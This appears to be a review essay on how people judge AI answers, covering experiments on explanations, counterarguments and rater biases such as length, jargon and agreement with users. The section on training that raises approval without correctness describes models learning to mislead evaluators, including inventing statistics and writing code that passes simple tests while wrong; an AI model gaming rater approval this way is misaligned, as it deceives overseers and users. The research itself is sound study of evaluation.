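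Across the experiments, people with a high need for cognition were best at resisting persuasion, which agrees with older research on attitudes. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, which suggests that some of the model's success had nothing to do with its explanations, but this is only a correlation. The model may have flattered people who were already starting to accept its answer. Testing this would require instructing it to flatter some people and not others while giving both groups the same argument.

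## Experiments on what helps people reject a wrong AI answer

If people accept wrong answers because of a particular mechanism, a remedy aimed at that mechanism should help them. For example, paying people for accuracy should help if they aren't trying, and showing them a counterargument should help if they haven't thought of one. A successful remedy is therefore evidence about the cause of the error, but not proof, because one remedy can work in several ways. A remedy also has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make them suspicious of every answer.

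### Exam problems that participants could not solve

Palod and colleagues studied people who had little chance of checking an answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering institutes. The participants had studied these subjects, so they could engage with an explanation, but most could not have solved the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong.

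The experiment had five conditions, with 25 people in each. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups each also saw one of the following: R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations afterwards.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Explanation rated helpful |
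|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | – |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 83.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 64.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 72.4% |

Many papers report only precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accept). When half the answers are wrong, the acceptance rate for wrong answers is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. For the two-sided explanation, this gives 0.677 × 0.409 / 0.591, or 47%. The same calculation gives about 53% for the answer alone, 58% for the one-sided explanation and 55% for the trace. These results are all within about a point of the rates in the table.

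In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people told right answers from wrong ones as well with the trace as with the two-sided explanation, and better with any kind of explanation than with the answer alone. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanation improves this ability. The trace also raised overall acceptance from 57% to 65%, while the two-sided explanation left it at 57%.

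False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest (47%) among people who saw only the answer, and between 41% and 44% in the other groups. Palod and colleagues nevertheless say that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust. They acknowledge the high figure in the answer-only group and suggest that those participants knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation.

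Most of the differences are also small compared with sampling error. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 points, and probably more because each person contributed several judgments. Compared with the answer alone, acceptance of wrong answers was 7 points lower with the two-sided explanation and 4 points higher with the one-sided explanation, a difference of 11 points between the two explanations. The study therefore leaves open whether any of the explanations changed how often people accept wrong answers. Detecting a true 7-point drop reliably would take at least 180 people in each condition. The clearest effects are on right answers, which people accepted about 14 points more often with a one-sided explanation or a trace, roughly twice the standard error.

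Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful (56% correct) than when they did not (67%). They accepted 87% of the answers whose traces they found helpful and 36% of the others. This is consistent with people mistaking a feeling of understanding for evidence that the answer is right. However, participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

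### Law-school questions and fact-checks

Explanations helped much more in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 science and engineering students, 20 per condition, ten questions each along with ChatGPT-5's answers, four of which were wrong. "Recovery" means that a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

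| | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Recovery rose by 20 percentage points with the AI's explanations, whereas it would have fallen if they had only made students more accepting. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery and overall accuracy, so one may be a misprint. But a rough calculation from the percentages puts the rise at 2.7 standard errors if the judgments were independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

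Students counted as recovering from an AI error only if they chose the correct answer, not if they rejected the AI's answer and chose another wrong one. The explanations may therefore have helped students solve the question, for example by setting out how the argument worked, without making them better at noticing the AI's mistake. Even with the explanations, students failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

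The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern. Recovery was lowest with the AI's written explanations (16%) and highest with its probabilities (38%), although the differences between conditions were not quite significant (p = 0.055). In a separate experiment, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and an explanation afterwards. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation, but the explanation made them more confident.

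In a larger study, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The AI got half of them wrong. Everyone could also open the two documents on which each verdict was based. One group saw an explanation that quoted or summarised this evidence to justify the verdict, and another saw one that used it to explain how certain the AI was. The rest saw only a restatement of the verdict and the AI's certainty, which is close to an empty explanation.

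People used 36% of the wrong verdicts and 73% of the correct ones with the restatement, 39% and 76% with the explanation of the verdict, and 32% and 71% with the explanation of certainty. Neither explanation made a significant difference, and the gap between correct and wrong verdicts was 37 to 39 points in all three groups. With about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed an effect of several points. People who didn't use a verdict chose to "do more research" instead, which does not necessarily mean they thought the AI was wrong.

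The explanations did change what people read. In the restatement group, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation often gave people enough information to decide without reading everything. Reading less didn't make their decisions noticeably worse in this study, but the documents behind the explanations were one click away, so people could check them when an explanation seemed doubtful.

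Another experiment, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), gave people a source document either alone, with relevant passages from it, or with an AI's explanation. Both additions made checking the AI's answers faster without reducing overall accuracy. But the explanation made people rely on those answers more and miss errors as a result, while the passages made them rely on the answers less. Readers can compare a passage or an explanation with the answer, but an explanation also gives them a conclusion.

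### The cost of checking

These results may differ because some answers are easier to check than others. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh up whether to do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. In many earlier experiments, the explanations didn't make checking much easier. For example, reading an explanation of an answer about a passage took about as much effort as reading the passage.

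In five studies, a total of 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, they followed it less often when they got an explanation, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also followed wrong advice less often when correct answers paid more. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when they were easier to follow or the maze was harder.

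Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment had only a weak financial incentive to check the AI's answers. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half the answers were right, so someone who accepted all of them would earn an average of 12.5 cents per problem, and a perfect check would add only another 12.5 cents. The base pay was about 15 cents a minute. For someone who valued their time at that rate, a check was worthwhile only if it took less than 50 seconds. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the limit would have been 10 seconds. Accepting an answer unchecked can therefore be reasonable, especially when the system is usually right.

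This account fits many of the results. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an explanation, and both the question and the explanation are in words. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate each sentence back into shapes and positions. The exam problems were too hard for most participants, so they could not check the explanations. In the fact-checking study, everyone could easily consult the evidence, so an explanation could add little.

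The effect of difficulty also appears within the exam study. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80% of the time without an explanation and between 62% and 79% of the time with one. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem were right 47% of the time without an explanation and between 51% and 59% with one. These groups are small, but *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with more capable participants. In that study, 19 students who had passed a placement test judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems. They were right 84% of the time with the answer alone and 81% with the model's reasoning. They could apparently check the answers well enough without help.

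But only the maze studies deliberately varied how easy the explanations were to check, so crediting ease of checking is partly an after-the-fact interpretation. The LSAT experiment and the puzzle experiments also differed in which models they used and how good the explanations were. An explanation can also be easy to read but hard to check. A summary of a reasoning trace takes less effort to read than the full trace, but it may leave out the step that contains the mistake. In Palod and colleagues' study, people were slightly worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones with summaries than with traces, though the difference could be due to chance.

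### The layout of the reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats for presenting an AI's reasoning with 50 participants. GPT-5 wrote all the reasoning, which originally led to the right answer. The researchers then planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the examples and asked participants to find it. The table shows four of the formats.

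| | Found the planted error | Reported an error where there was none | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, followed by its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Readers were much worse at finding errors in the most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, than in plain text. A plan may make reasoning look well organised without making each step easier to check. The false-alarm rates are weaker evidence, because each is based on only about 25 judgments, and the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to about three people.

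Participants in the experiment also knew that they were looking for errors, so they did not have to decide whether checking was worth the effort, as people normally do. Their task was to find a faulty step, not to decide whether to accept a wrong answer. The formats came from different prompts, so the texts differed in length and wording as well as layout. Lim and colleagues therefore show that presentation can affect how easily people find an error, but they do not show that plain text would make people reject more wrong answers.

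Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting explanations helped AI models, acting as judges, to recognise wrong answers only when the rewriting added information. For mathematics, a model compared its solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the explanation to bring out any inconsistencies. For factual questions, the researchers added the results of an outside fact-check. People may find a clear layout more useful than AI judges do, but the results suggest that better presentation can only help so much, because it cannot supply missing facts that the reader needs.

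### Deciding first, pauses and warnings

Researchers have also tried to make people think harder without changing the explanation. They use "cognitive forcing functions", designs that compel people to engage with the task, such as making them decide before they see the AI's answer or making them wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced reliance on wrong predictions, but also on right ones.

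Deciding before seeing the AI's advice is not enough to ensure that people reject wrong answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two difficult LSAT questions and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. On the LSAT questions, where the advice was right half the time, accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. It would have reached 62% if participants had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, so they achieved just under 40% of the possible improvement.

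The experiment compared ordinary advice with three alternatives:

- A warning reminded people to verify the information.
- Coloured highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- An implicit answer gave the argument but left people to work out which answer it supported.

None of these significantly improved accuracy on the LSAT questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, the interventions reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice, which is the likelihood ratio of their acceptance. Suppose people follow 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, and a warning lowers these rates to 45% and 30%. Overreliance falls, but the ratio is still 1.5.

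A standard warning might have this effect because it accompanies right and wrong answers alike, so it can make people more careful but can't help them identify which answers to reject. Highlighting could do so in principle, but the probability of a word is an imperfect guide to the truth of a claim. A word in a true statement may have a low probability only because a synonym would fit equally well, and every word of a false statement may have a high probability.

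### Arguments against the answer

Showing people counterarguments is a more direct way to get them to consider how an answer could be wrong. Support theory predicts that counterarguments make any answer seem less probable, so they will help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the arguments against the wrong answers are more convincing.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested counterarguments with laypeople answering school science questions and with doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions. For each of 30 decisions, participants gave their own answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When trust was high, doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that they had initially disagreed with, compared with 8% when trust was lower.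 When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that they had initially disagreed with, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore had the AI give reasons why it might be wrong only when a participant's trust was above 8. In these cases, overreliance fell by 10–23% across versions of the experiment, and the accuracy of people's final decisions rose by 8–20%. The sum of overreliance and underreliance fell by 19–36%, so in at least one version people must also have rejected fewer right answers. This is stronger evidence than a fall in overreliance alone that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

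Counterarguments worked less well when the AI gave them every time. With an overconfident AI, people with high trust who always saw counterarguments did worse than those who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may read counterarguments less closely if they always appear, as they would in a standard two-sided explanation.

When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer also reduced overreliance and improved their decisions, though it gave them no new information. Some people must therefore have been able to do better but decided too quickly, and counterarguments may help partly by slowing people down. A pause should help less if someone lacks the knowledge to use the extra time.

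The gains from both remedies are uncertain. Each condition had only 20 or 30 participants, and the main comparisons used only the decisions they made when their trust was high. Because a remedy can affect trust, the people whose trust stayed high may have differed between conditions. Raters would be harder to help this way because they seldom get the feedback these participants used to decide how much to trust the AI.

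### Accountability and explaining the answer

Making raters accountable, for example by having them defend their verdicts to a colleague, gives them a reason to check the AI's answer, much as higher pay does. It should therefore help most where checking is possible but tedious. When raters can't check an answer, they may instead look for a verdict that is easy to defend, such as accepting an answer that comes with a fluent explanation.

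Having raters explain the answer in their own words should help if it exposes a step they can't justify, but it could also make them less confident in general. An experiment could separate these effects by having some raters explain the answer and others copy it out. Compared with copying, explaining should mainly reduce acceptance of wrong answers if it exposes gaps, but should reduce acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally if it only lowers confidence.

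## Evidence from raters' choices between AI answers

Raters whose judgments train AI models often see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers and public comparison sites have collected many such choices, and researchers use them to estimate which features of an answer raters prefer. These choices have an advantage over those made in an artificial experiment because they come from the kind of work used to train the models. But answers that differ in length or tone usually differ in other ways too, so it is hard to tell which differences affected the raters' choices.

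### Estimating the weight of a cue

The usual method is logistic regression, which estimates how much each difference between two answers changes the odds that a rater picks one of them. In an invented example, raters have judged 400 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer.

| | Pairs | Longer answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the longer answer is right | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Both are right or both are wrong | 100 | 60 (60%) |
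| Only the shorter answer is right | 100 | 20 (20%) |

When the answers are equally correct, the odds that a rater chooses the longer one are 1.5 to 1. They rise to 9 to 1 if only the longer answer is right and fall to 1 to 4 if only the shorter one is. Being longer therefore multiplies an answer's odds by 1.5, and being the only right answer multiplies them by 6. A regression gives the natural logarithms of these multipliers, 0.41 for length and 1.79 for correctness.

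A researcher who didn't know which answers were right would see only that raters chose the longer answer in 260 of the 400 pairs. The researcher would estimate the weight of length at 0.62, about 50% above its true value, because the longer answers were also right more often. Even raters who ignored length could seem to favour it. If they picked the right answer 90% of the time when only one was right, and otherwise chose at random, they would still choose the longer answer in 240 pairs. A correlation between length and approval is therefore not enough to show bias towards length.

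### Rankings that adjust for style

Public comparison sites rarely know which answers are right, but they can measure style. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of these sites, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry model that the site used for its rankings. With length as the only style feature, the formula is

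log odds that A wins = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The regression estimates γ, the weight of length, together with the strength of every model. Length is measured in tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. The difference in length is divided by the two answers' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02).

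LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind the site, adjusted its rankings for length and formatting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose, while GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models. Length affected raters' choices more than headings, bold type or lists did. But Li and colleagues warn that longer answers may really be better, for example when an answer to a reasoning question includes the working. Adjusting for length could then penalise a model for including material that improved its answers.

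Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, based on comparisons users made during ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth place to tenth. Adjusting for formatting moved o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

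Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they took the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but accepts that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. About 89% of these users had a college degree, and more than half had an advanced or professional one. This suggests that general education is not enough to stop people from favouring longer answers, though these users weren't necessarily experts on the questions they asked.

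Length matters less in some datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a bias it calls consistent but modest. Most pairs in that dataset were close in length, so raters had few chances to show a strong preference for longer answers.

### Changing one feature at a time

Rewriting an answer can separate a feature from what usually accompanies it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied people's choices between rewritten answers and their choices in 2,500 existing pairs from data used to train reward models. In the existing pairs, when only one answer had a list or similar structure, people preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time.

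For the rewritten pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o make answers longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people compared the two versions of each answer, with 100 pairs for each feature. On average, people slightly preferred the version with less of the feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to prefer the version with more of it (+0.36). On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time.

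The correlation between jargon and human approval was also lower in the rewritten pairs than in the existing ones. Raters may have preferred the answers with more jargon in the existing pairs for other reasons. The rewriting may also have gone too far. In one example, GPT-4o replaced a plain remark about body weight with one about "adipocyte lipolysis", and jargon that replaces ordinary words can put readers off. Most participants also had to justify their choices in writing, which may have made them more careful than ordinary raters. Still, the gap between people and reward models means that a model's tendency to favor jargon is poor evidence that its raters liked jargon. The reward model may have exaggerated a weak pattern in their choices.

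### Assertive answers and missed errors

In an early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had one group of crowdworkers score 900 AI and reference answers for overall quality and another group mark ten kinds of error in them. When they regressed the scores on the errors, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

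People may have cared about the truth but overlooked the errors. Crowdworkers' agreement score was 0.64 for factual errors, compared with 0.94 for refusals. If they missed many factual errors, the regression would underestimate how much a *noticed* error lowered the score.

The second experiment supports this explanation. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write in different styles, including cautious and assertive ones, and had crowdworkers judge 1,500 answers. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

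The researchers admit that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, but this could mean either that assertive answers seem better or that better answers seem more assertive. Another result suggests that general impressions affect judgments of truth. When crowdworkers saw an answer to a different question from the one asked, they marked more factual errors in it, although the mismatch did not affect whether its statements were true.

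### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with the person who asked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three preference datasets and separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with mistaken ones. An AI grader classified the users' claims and scored how far each answer supported them. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

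| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. A 59% preference is modest, but training can amplify it.

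Much of this preference was reasonable, because raters favoured agreement with valid claims. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the preference was strongest for mistaken claims about morals and relationships. Users there were often judging replies to their own opinions, while the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF were imagining themselves as the user. That could explain the difference, but so could the different questions and answers in the datasets.

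Raters' preference for agreement didn't consistently weaken as the user's claim became more consequential. It rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. These results depend on the AI grader, which matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

### Clear answers and well-sourced ones

People may choose a worse answer because it is easier to use. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) asked crowdworkers which of two short answers to a search question they trusted more. The better answer was based on relevant documents that covered the question well, while the other used no documents or covered only one aspect of the topic.

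Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons. In the other 216, they either trusted both equally or trusted the worse answer more. Many participants preferred the worse answer, and their comments often praised it for being clearer, more detailed or more practical. Specific examples also made answers seem more trustworthy, whether or not they were accurate.

When participants saw the same pairs again with explanations, they trusted the better answer more in 165 comparisons. These explanations were truthful notes about the answers, not arguments for them. One stated that the worse answer had "no traceable origin", while the better answer came with a list of supporting passages. The improvement therefore shows that people can use an honest warning, but not that they could have found the problem themselves. Sources influenced people mainly on factual and technical questions.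 On matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film, some participants said they didn't need sources.

These numbers come from only 21 people, and six of them provided 180 of the 300 comparisons. Which answer was "better" also depended on the answers' documents and coverage, so a participant who chose the other answer had not necessarily accepted a false claim.

### Training that raises approval without correctness

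If raters reward convincing arguments, a model trained on their approval could become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators were experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could write their own tests for it.

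The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model based either on Chatbot Arena votes or on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. They then compared evaluations before and after training. The figures for wrong outputs cover only cases the model got wrong both times.

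| | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 9.4, 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases, while correctness barely improved. In the second case, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 points, but overall approval rose by only 6. If about half the answers were wrong, evaluators must have accepted fewer right answers, so they became worse at telling right from wrong.

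Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers sometimes contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence looked more relevant. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics that the model had made up. The evaluators used the full three minutes both times, so they don't seem to have put in less effort. But most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators could check only parts of the passage. The programs the model wrote after training were harder to read but often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote.

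The main criticism, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, is that major bugs in training may explain much of the result. The training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, so the model usually lacked the text it needed to answer correctly. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

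Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with the full passages, a different model and an instruction to reason step by step. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy was much lower but, unlike in their copy of the original setup, it didn't fall during training. So the missing text explains only part of the difference. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluations.

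Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. The second point is partly reasonable, since evaluators with three minutes also had to rely largely on how an argument sounded. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning these limits, so it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models more misleading. It is still good evidence that experienced readers accept many wrong answers when the arguments are convincing and time is short. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

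### What a choice leaves out

Surge AI, a company with a commercial interest in criticising votes by volunteers, describes a Chatbot Arena user who preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has just over half the area. Surge AI says that the wrong answer won because it looked more confident. But the vote would have been the same if the user had read only the first few lines, not known how to compare the pans, or noticed the mistake but liked the rest of the recipe.

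*compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's site for comparing AI answers, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting. A regression can show that these features correlate with approval, but it can't distinguish a user who skimmed both answers from one who read them closely and found the longer one more useful.

Even when raters favour correct answers, we can tell little about whether they checked them. In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people called 39 of 96 pairs of answers equally good. On the other 57, they agreed with an AI judge's correctness score 41 times, or 72% (95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). They may have checked the facts, or they may have preferred the more correct answers because those were clearer. The ties could also include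 pairs in which one answer was wrong and nobody noticed.

Raters' comments help only a little, because people don't always know what influenced them. Developers can learn more from how long raters spent on each answer, whether they opened its sources and what tests they ran. Developers could also plant an error in some answers and ask raters to point to it after they choose. A rater who prefers the faulty answer and can't find the error probably missed it when choosing, while one who finds it straight away may have noticed it earlier and decided it didn't matter.
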